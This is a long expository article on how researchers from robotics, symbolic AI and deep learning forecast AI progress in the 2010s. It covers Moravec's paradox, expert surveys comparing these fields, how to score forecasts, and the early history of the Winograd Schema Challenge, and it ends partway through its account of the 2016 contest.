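# How robotics, symbolic-AI and deep-learning researchers forecast AI in the 2010s, and whose forecasts held up

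## Three research traditions and how to judge their forecasts

Researchers have made forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field got its name. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched the field, wrote that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that predictions this plausible have rarely turned out so wrong. Researchers kept making predictions, and they had new reason to in the 2010s, when programs that learn from data became good at recognising speech and pictures within a few years.

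Many of the people who forecast AI in the 2010s came from three research traditions. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit facts and rules that a program reasons over. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with adjustable settings, on large amounts of data. Robotics builds machines that sense and act in the physical world, with or without learning. As of the end of 2026, many of the dates these researchers gave have passed, so we can check whether the three groups expected different things and whose expectations held up.

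In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) named the three abilities at issue when he wrote that robotics and AI remained "challenged in several fundamental areas like manipulation, common sense reasoning and natural language understanding".

Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday inferences that any adult makes without effort, such as that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. The example comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both of New York University, whose 2015 paper *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* reviewed what AI had achieved on the problem.

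Language understanding means using the meaning of text or speech well enough to answer questions, translate, summarise or converse. An English speaker knows that "working" means labouring when it describes an electrician and functioning when it describes a telephone, and German uses a different verb for each. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus found that Google Translate chose the right verbs in short sentences but swapped them when a few extra words separated the noun from "working".

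Manipulation means grasping, moving and using objects with a robotic hand or gripper, such as lifting one glass from a crowded tray. The abilities overlap. A robot waiter that can lift the glass still needs common sense to know not to pour wine into it if there is a dead cockroach inside.

### What each tradition built and learned

Symbolic researchers tried to give programs common sense directly. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, described how they wrote everyday knowledge as statements in a logical language and had a program draw inferences from them. Given that Lassie is a dog, that dogs are mammals and that mammals are furry, the program concludes that Lassie is furry. It can also use a default, such as that birds fly, which applies to a robin but is overridden for a penguin. By 2015 this work had produced well-understood theories of categories, time,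 actions and their effects, and how one quantity rises or falls with another.

The largest attempt to scale it up was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 as a ten-year project. His team set out to enter by hand the knowledge in 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader must already know to follow them. Three decades later, the version for researchers held 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Outsiders could not tell how much common sense that amounted to because, as Davis and Marcus complained, the project had never published a systematic evaluation.

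Much of the more mathematical work had no program to evaluate. Researchers counted it as progress if they proved something about their logic or showed that a theory could handle an interesting example. Those working on qualitative spatial reasoning wrote more than a thousand papers in over twenty years, but very few of them addressed a commonsense problem that might ever arise.

The work did teach researchers how much an ordinary inference involves. Davis and Marcus took the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer, Woltz, finds his horse's severed head in his bed. To follow it, a viewer must understand that Hagen put the head there expecting Woltz to realise who had done it and to conclude that Hagen could just as easily have him killed. Researchers did not know how to represent all of that reasoning, let alone automate it. They had also met what Davis and Marcus call the long tail.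 A few common cases make up most of any task, so early results look promising, but progress slows as the rare cases pile up. Researchers trained on these problems therefore had good reason to distrust a quick early success.

Deep-learning researchers began the decade with nearly the opposite experience. A neural network learns to recognise a cat by training on many labelled pictures, without anyone writing a rule for it. Training adjusts the whole network, so that early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to corners and parts of objects. Researchers measured progress by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems over time. In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that the method had "dramatically improved" speech recognition, the recognition and detection of objects in images, and work in drug discovery and genomics. The passage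 opens the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

Object recognition shaped what deep-learning researchers expected. It had long been a standard example of a problem too hard for machines, but performance rose sharply around 2012. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), notes that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s but lacked the computing power, which graphics chips later supplied. A researcher who saw this could reasonably expect more data and faster chips to overcome other old obstacles without a new theory of common sense. Davis and Marcus looked at language programs from the same years and saw systems that did well only on tasks that needed no deeper understanding.

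Roboticists had learned caution from working with hardware. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford connected cameras and arms to computers whose programs could already solve calculus problems. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He added that his university had since built two computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, while roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

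Moravec had also watched outsiders arrive with expert systems, neural nets or fuzzy logic, produce a neat demonstration and then get stuck on real problems. By the strict standard this implies, a machine has to act reliably among real objects, and a video of it doing so once proves little. Moravec was writing two decades before the 2010s, and by then robots were profitable in a few niches such as welding and painting cars. But the wider difficulty remained. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of jobs at risk, which Walsh re-examined, still listed complex perception and manipulation among the main barriers to automation.

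### Moravec's paradox

Moravec gave the pattern its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The idea that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but could not identify the cats until the 2010s.

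Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both well. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that ordinary computers of 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about level with them at chess or proving theorems, and a million times weaker at perception, movement and "related areas of common-sense knowledge". According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the people who made the field's most visible early predictions also underestimated how hard perception and commonsense reasoning were.

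Erdil suggests that the ordering feels backwards because people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outstrip everyone else. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, so it seems easy. He also narrows the evolutionary claim, arguing that a skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and if being better at it strongly helped animals survive and breed. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, which would explain why fluent chatbots came before capable household robots. But Erdil wrote in December 2024, when the chatbots already existed, so he was explaining that outcome rather than forecasting it.

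Narayanan rejects the paradox. He points out that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. Researchers talk little about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting which songs will be hits. Leaving those tasks out makes the rest show the paradox whether or not it is true. He adds that reasoning was easy for machines only in closed worlds like chess, because reasoning outside them needs common sense. Computer vision, once a favourite example of the paradox, stopped being used as one after 2012.

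These objections weaken the paradox more as a forecasting rule than as a record of what roboticists had run into. Moravec's own forecasts support this distinction. He expected that between 2000 and 2010 there would be a general-purpose robot that could handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, but no such machine appeared. He understood better than almost anyone that manipulation was hard, yet he still underestimated how long it would take.

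### Who belongs to which field

The three groups overlap. Moravec took his doctorate under John McCarthy, a Dartmouth organiser and a founder of symbolic AI. A roboticist who trains a neural network to control an arm belongs to both robotics and deep learning. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, fits none of the three. Davis and Marcus recall in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that Marcus sought Davis out when he returned to AI after a long break, because he saw the importance of Davis's 1990 textbook on commonsense knowledge.

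Where researchers published is a better guide to their tradition than membership of a learned society, which can span all three. When Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2016, those who replied included Hinton, a deep-learning researcher, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of symbolic expert systems, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist. Walsh used place of publication for his own survey. His AI experts were authors from two general AI conferences, and his robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference plus fellows of an engineering society's robotics branch. The general conferences accept both symbolic and deep-learning papers, so separating those two traditions also requires looking at what a person built.

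On these two criteria, Davis counts as a symbolic researcher, and Bengio, LeCun and Hinton as deep-learning researchers. The three received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for breakthroughs in deep neural networks, the subject of their lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. Moravec and Brooks are roboticists, and Brooks published a list of dated predictions in 2018. Roboticists who rely on learning carry both labels, and Marcus is still classed as a cognitive scientist.

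### Which statements can be scored

Credentials are a poor substitute for checking what somebody predicted. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and did better than the Dartmouth organisers, who, Armstrong and colleagues observe, should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure. Part of the trouble is that experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, which someone forecasting machine intelligence decades ahead cannot do.

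A public statement therefore earns a verdict only if it meets four conditions:

- it is first-hand, in the forecaster's own words;
- it dates from 2010 to 2019;
- it concerns a capability, something machines will or will not be able to do;
- it has a time limit or a condition that somebody can test.

The first condition guards against faulty memory. People misremember their failed predictions as successes, so Armstrong and colleagues judge the words written at the time and disregard later clarifications. The last condition excludes many forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts and found many too vague to check. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 can't, because it leaves open whether a machine that passes IQ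 tests and does nothing else would qualify. Muehlhauser still allows a loosely worded forecast to be judged when every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Walsh's remark about the three challenged areas isn't scored because it describes 2017 and makes no prediction.

The third condition separates two claims that forecasters often make together. A capability forecast concerns what machines will do, and a method forecast concerns which approach will get them there. Armstrong and colleagues draw a similar line between "timelines", which date a milestone, and "plans", which claim that a given approach will succeed. In 1991 Moravec made a capability forecast that a robot would handle most objects by 2010, and a method forecast that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robotics, with researchers adding animal-like skills a few at a time. Either could have come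 true without the other. Similarly, a critic of neural networks might be wrong about how soon a program would pass some test but right that it would need explicit symbols to do it.

There is some evidence that researchers' views on which approaches matter most are unrelated to when they expect advanced AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches would contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents could choose several. Artificial neural networks drew 39.6%, logic-based systems 21.3% and robotics 4.1%. A separate question asked when such machines would exist, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the two sets of answers. For instance, people who thought a physical body crucial did not expect a later date.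 The sample leaned heavily on two specialist conferences, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Some forecasters say how confident they are, and the Brier score makes use of that. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of events, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

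Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability that each of three events will happen by the same deadline. The first two happen and the third does not.

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program passes a school science test | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| A program summarises a novel accurately | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
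| A robot clears any dinner table | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.07** | | **0.29** |

Ben did worse than if he had said 50% every time, although he beat Ana on the robot question. If he had answered only that question, he would have scored 0.01 and looked like the better forecaster. Muehlhauser warns against comparing the scores of people who forecast different events, because their questions differ in difficulty and the scores therefore don't show who forecasts better. A fair comparison between fields requires researchers from each to answer the same questions.

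Such contests are rare, and Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters also seldom put a number on their confidence. Without one, a prediction can only be marked right or wrong, so someone who was 55% sure gets the same mark as someone who was 95% sure.

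## Surveys that compared researchers by field

In early 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked AI researchers and roboticists the same eight questions. It was the most direct comparison of the two fields in the 2010s, and he found that their answers differed very little. Differences were larger in other surveys, mainly between people trying to build a general intelligence and everyone else.

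### AI researchers and roboticists in 2017

Walsh followed up the 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. They had started from 70 occupations, which a small workshop of economists and machine-learning researchers marked as at risk within two decades or not. (Machine learning includes deep learning.) Walsh wanted to know how several hundred specialists would mark the same list.

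Walsh surveyed 200 AI researchers who had published at one of two general AI conferences, AAAI in 2015 or IJCAI in 2011. He also sent questionnaires to robotics researchers until he had at least 100 replies, ending with 101. Another 548 responses came from readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, who served as a sample of the interested public. After sorting the occupations, respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Walsh defined as a computer that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions.

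| | Robotics researchers | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The roboticists marked about two fewer occupations than the AI researchers, and Walsh's test gave that gap a p-value of 0.096. This means that if the two fields had the same average, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten. Researchers usually require less than one in twenty, so Walsh reported no significant difference.

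Walsh's results don't rule out a gap between the two fields, however. His published averages and spreads are compatible with roboticists marking, on average, anywhere from 4.6 fewer occupations than AI researchers to 0.4 more. Even a gap of 4.6 would be modest compared with the disagreement within each field, where the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average, was more than ten occupations.

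The four-year gap in the 50% dates is less reliable than it looks. Respondents chose from eight options: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 or never. Walsh estimated each median by linear interpolation between the two nearest options. Nobody could choose 2061 or 2065, which both lie between 2050 and 2075, so the gap comes from a slightly different split of answers among the options. For a 10% chance, the order reverses, and the roboticists' date is two years earlier. The 90% dates are even rougher because they fall after 2100, the last year offered.

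Both groups of specialists were far more cautious than the public, whose 50% date came more than twenty years earlier. On this evidence, forecasts hardly differed between AI and robotics specialists.

The two groups could have similar totals and still disagree about particular kinds of work. If roboticists doubted that machines would take over manual jobs, and AI researchers doubted that they would take over jobs done in words, both might mark about 30 occupations, but different ones. Walsh had the data to check this, since every respondent judged all 70 occupations. He discussed individual occupations in his 2018 journal article, but he combined the AI researchers and roboticists and compared them with the public, so the article doesn't show whether the two fields differed on manual or language work. Of the combined specialists, 31% thought the technical writer's job was likely to be automated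 within two decades, against 54% of the public. For civil engineers the figures were 6% and 30%.

The AI researchers in Walsh's survey also can't represent deep-learning researchers, because their conferences included different traditions of AI research and some of the researchers had published in 2011, before neural networks became the dominant approach to object recognition.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) partly fills that gap. It reports a survey of 352 authors from the two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, who answered in May and June 2016. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057. Grace and colleagues compared this with Walsh's 2061 and 2065 and took the closeness of the dates as a sign that the three groups barely differed.

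However, the two surveys defined HLMI differently. Grace and colleagues required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than the other survey's standard of matching a typical person in most professions. If the definitions are taken literally, the machine-learning researchers expected something harder slightly sooner, so they may have been more optimistic. The comparison isn't precise enough to confirm this, because small changes of wording shifted the answers by far more than four or eight years. Grace and colleagues also acknowledged that experts from different fields might agree about HLMI and still disagree about other things.

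### Researchers who set out to build general intelligence

There is a clearer gap between researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and other AI researchers. Most AI researchers in the 2010s worked on narrower problems, and AGI had its own small conferences. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people from those conferences and three other groups, using the definition of HLMI that Walsh later borrowed.

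| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group's 50% date was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. AGI researchers were also the most likely to reply and gave 42% of the answers, which helps explain why the median for the whole survey was 2040 when three of the four groups gave 2048 or later. As a summary of AI experts' views, the 2040 figure is therefore skewed towards the optimists.

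Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy and theory group as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily, yet its median forecast was slightly earlier than that of the most-cited authors. Sceptics may have been less likely to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the conference, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They saw no sign that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

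Müller and Bostrom's finding that the approach a person favoured had no relevant link with the date they gave is only limited evidence against a field effect. They gave no coefficients, so a reader can't tell how large a link they might have missed. Only about seven of the 170 respondents chose robotics. Two in five chose neural networks, but the sample included philosophers and psychologists, and a person who thinks neural networks will matter doesn't necessarily build them.

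Five years later, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, measured the AGI gap more carefully. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at ICML (machine learning), IJCAI (AI in general) and a conference in Prague on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, rather than asking about one distant goal. For the two higher figures they asked separately about a collection of narrow systems and a single broadly capable one, which made five scenarios.

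They then used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate the effect of each of four factors while holding the others fixed: the conference a person attended, job, region of residence and gender. People at the human-level-AI conference in Prague expected every scenario sooner. In the four scenarios covering 90% or 99% of tasks, their expected wait was roughly half as long as other people's, and the p-values were all 0.002 or lower. For 50% of tasks, the wait was about a third shorter, but the p-value was 0.061, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it says that conference had a significant effect on all forecasts. The Prague attendees also gave narrower ranges, so they were more confident in their forecasts.

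Comparing the machine-learning researchers at ICML with the general AI researchers at IJCAI would have been more useful for studying differences between traditions. But the conferences took place back to back in Stockholm, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated their attendees as one group of 119. The significant result therefore doesn't show whether the two sets of attendees differed. Most of the disagreement also remains unexplained, since all the factors in the model together accounted for between 6% and 16% of the variation in people's 50% dates.

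Public statements show a similar pattern to the surveys. The research group AI Impacts sorted a collection of published predictions by who had made them, and turned each into the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians:

- futurists: 2031
- AGI researchers: 2033
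- other AI researchers: 2051
- everyone else: 2101

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the largest between any two groups of researchers in these sources, but it is based on little data. People made these forecasts over at least twelve years, so a group that happened to forecast later would tend to name later dates. Some of the forecasts came from interviews that Alexander Kruel held with experts starting in 2011, described in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. AI Impacts counted ten AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers among the 27 interviewees whose answers went into the collection.

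In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had reached a very different conclusion from the same collection. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and found that the two sets looked alike. If that were right, even working in AI would make no visible difference to a forecast, so there would be little point in comparing fields.

AI Impacts traced the result to a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each prediction was made, not who was an expert, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry covered experts who gave a date without any reasons, but also outsiders who relied on what experts thought. Experts who argued from a model were listed under a different entry and so counted as non-experts. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

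Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by group. AGI researchers put human-level AI between 10 and 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside all the groups. Half of the outsiders' predictions were for more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers'. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the earlier finding of no difference was mistaken.

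Four sources agree that AGI researchers expected human-level machines sooner, though two of them are analyses of the same collection. One likely reason is that people who think such a machine is near are more willing to spend a career on it. This isn't a difference between robotics, symbolic AI and deep learning. Attendees of the 2018 meeting in Prague, for example, shared a goal more than a method. The meeting also hosted a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning and a conference on designs inspired by the brain.

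### Region and wording made more difference

These gaps are small beside one that Grace and colleagues found in their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, between respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia and those who had taken it in North America. The Asian group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and the North American group within 74. All respondents had published at the same two conferences, so this 44-year difference arose within a single field. After allowing for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question, Grace and colleagues estimated that the North American group expected to wait nearly three times as long as the Asian group. Seniority and citations made no detectable difference.

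The regional gap varied with the question. Both groups expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in a little over ten years, and their forecasts differed by less than half a year. For a retail salesperson's job, their forecasts differed by ten years. People can picture both jobs, so concreteness alone doesn't explain why the groups agreed on one and not the other.

This also matters for Walsh's result, because he reported where the readers he surveyed lived but not where his researchers came from. If one of his two groups of researchers included more people educated in Asia, that alone could have produced the four-year gap between them or hidden a larger one.

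Wording had an even bigger effect. Grace and colleagues asked most people about HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers. They asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years and of full automation in 122. Full automation shouldn't come later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

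The two questions were nearly the same, but the forecasts they produced differed by 77 years. People who received the occupation version had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

The survey questions also varied in whether they fixed the date or the probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median answer of 40 years when the question was how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance. The median was only 30% when the question was how likely HLMI was within 40 years, although consistent respondents would have given 50%. Fixing the date led to later forecasts across nearly everything the survey covered.

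The table compares these effects with the gaps between fields. All the figures are for a 50% chance of human-level AI, though definitions of that term vary.

| What differed | Earlier answer | Later answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers or roboticists (Walsh) | 2061 | 2065 | 4 years |
| AGI conferences or most-cited AI authors (Müller and Bostrom) | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years |
| AGI researchers or other AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2033 | 2051 | 18 years |
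| First degree in Asia or in North America (Grace and colleagues) | 30 years away | 74 years away | 44 years |
| Every task or every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | 45 years away | 122 years away | 77 years |

The rows use different definitions and averaging methods, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but their order is still hard to dismiss. If rephrasing a question can move the answer by decades, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind, and a gap of a few years between two fields is weak evidence of what researchers in either one believed.

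*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the same effects in a much larger survey from October 2023. People educated in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

### What the surveys did not ask

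Most of these surveys asked when a machine would be able to do nearly everything, which would require common sense, language and manipulation. A respondent's date therefore depended on whichever ability they expected to come last. Someone who expected capable robot hands soon but language only in 2065 would give the same answer as someone who expected the reverse, so two fields could produce matching medians while disagreeing completely about which problem was hard.

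The 2016 survey included 32 narrower tasks, among them translating text and folding laundry, but only machine-learning researchers answered it. The 2023 survey repeated those tasks and added authors from four more venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, so answers could be compared across venues. Forecasts by authors from the two original machine-learning conferences differed from the rest by about three weeks for folding laundry, half a year for translation and three months for HLMI. However, two of the four added venues also specialise in machine learning, and none specialises in robotics. ChatGPT had also been out for almost a year by then, so the near agreement may not reflect what the same communities thought in 2015.

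The economist Robin Hanson came closer to separating the abilities. From 2012 he informally asked AI experts, about 15 of them according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He published several of the answers in *AI Progress Estimate*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Claire Cardie, who worked on language, thought her field had come 20% of the way. Aaron Dollar, who worked on robotic grasping, thought his had come less than 1%, though he had noticed progress speeding up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists a lower estimate for language, 10%, which Henry Kautz gave later, in 2016.

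Hanson turned such answers into dates by assuming steady progress, which neither researcher had predicted. On that assumption, Cardie's estimate meant another 80 years for language, and Dollar's meant nearly two thousand for grasping. The order was right, since fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots, but the wait for language was much too long.

Cardie judged only language and Dollar judged only grasping, so it is also unclear whether Dollar gave the lower figure because roboticists are cautious or because grasping had made less progress. Telling these apart would have required asking each researcher about the other's problem.

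Relying on conference lists is another weakness, because researchers don't always publish where their tradition would suggest. Symbolic researchers are the hardest to identify in these surveys. Neither Walsh nor Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported them separately, and the closest substitute is the roughly one-fifth of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who ticked logic-based systems.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows drew 80 replies, including some from each of the three traditions. He asked when they expected superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to Walsh, none of the respondents expected it within ten years, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away, and 25% answered "never". These totals don't show how the answers differed between traditions.

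It is also too early to tell from the surveys which group was right. As of the end of 2026, even the earliest group median for a 50% chance, the futurists' 2031, is still in the future. Some of the dates for a 10% chance have passed, but an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence is only weak evidence against those forecasts.

For his book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked 23 well-known figures in AI to name the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, and most of the other 18 wanted their guesses to stay anonymous. Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print theirs, which were the earliest (2029) and the latest (2200). According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, Kurzweil had little patience with colleagues who had what he called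 "engineer's pessimism". The group was suitable for comparing fields, but because most of the guesses were published without names, readers cannot tell whether the other roboticists Ford interviewed gave dates close to Brooks's.

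## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a commonsense test set by symbolic-AI researchers

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of commonsense reasoning. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the sentences that inspired it. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped him develop it. All three came from the symbolic tradition and thought a program would probably need explicit knowledge of the everyday world to pass. In November 2019 a neural network trained on text scored 90% on the test.

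### How one word changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The best-known pair is about a trophy:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

A program has to choose whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People get both right because they know an object won't fit if it is too large or its container is too small.

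Pairing the sentences defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50% if the examiner chooses one of the two at random. The same is true of any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word.

The designers also tried to keep the changed word from giving the answer away. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear close together. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. A good schema had to be "Google-proof",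 meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large collection of text would reliably find the answer.

The statistics Levesque and colleagues had in mind were mostly counts of which words occur together. Such counts do little to show who "she" is when Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received", because the two verbs appear in much the same contexts. Winograd's own example, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence, seemed even harder. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two verbs could switch the answer from one group to the other. A reader needs to know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave, which the sentence doesn't explain.

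### What the designers predicted and what they argued

Some of the 2012 paper's claims were not forecasts. Levesque and colleagues called the challenge "far beyond the current state of the art", which described the programs of the day. They also argued that any program that answered correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that people would call thinking. This claim left open when a program would pass.

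The test's designers came closest to a forecast in saying they believed the symbolic approach remained the "most likely path to success". They thought a system would need common sense about space, time, emotions, social life and much else to pass, and that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much". They gave no date or probability, and they wrote "so be it" about the possibility that statistical methods would work better.

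Levesque also made the challenge the subject of "On Our Best Behaviour", his speech accepting a research award from the AI conference IJCAI. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes the speech in its history of the test. Davis and Morgenstern wrote that retrospective with Gary Marcus and two researchers who had built systems to solve the schemas. Levesque did not co-write it, so its concessions are not necessarily his.

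In their 2015 review, Davis and Marcus were firmer about Winograd's example, writing that "no purely linguistic clue suffices" to resolve it. They thought it unrealistic to expect fully reliable answers from a program without a deep understanding of the text. But they set no deadline, and "fully reliable" is a high standard. They also recommended continuing every existing line of research, including extracting knowledge from web pages.

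Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-software company Nuance, helped organise a 2016 contest based on the test. In IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, he said he didn't think anybody would pass at the next contest, due in February 2018. He added that a convincing winner would have demonstrated "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

Other researchers expected programs to pass without common sense. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Hofstadter's email is the better evidence of what a sceptic expected at the time because his own words survive, whereas Hovy's remark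 comes from the later retrospective.

### From near chance to 90%

The organisers held their contest in New York in July 2016. Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, had managed only about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural second version. The first round therefore used 60 questions, each about an ambiguous pronoun in a passage without a second version. Most of the passages came from existing writing. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". Programs that did well would move on to a second round of schemas. The $25,000 prize required at least 90% in both rounds and a score no more than five points below people's.

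In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested 21 participants on 108 pronoun questions of this kind and 89 schemas. The participants chose the intended answer 91% of the time. For the contest, the organisers kept items on which people agreed very reliably.

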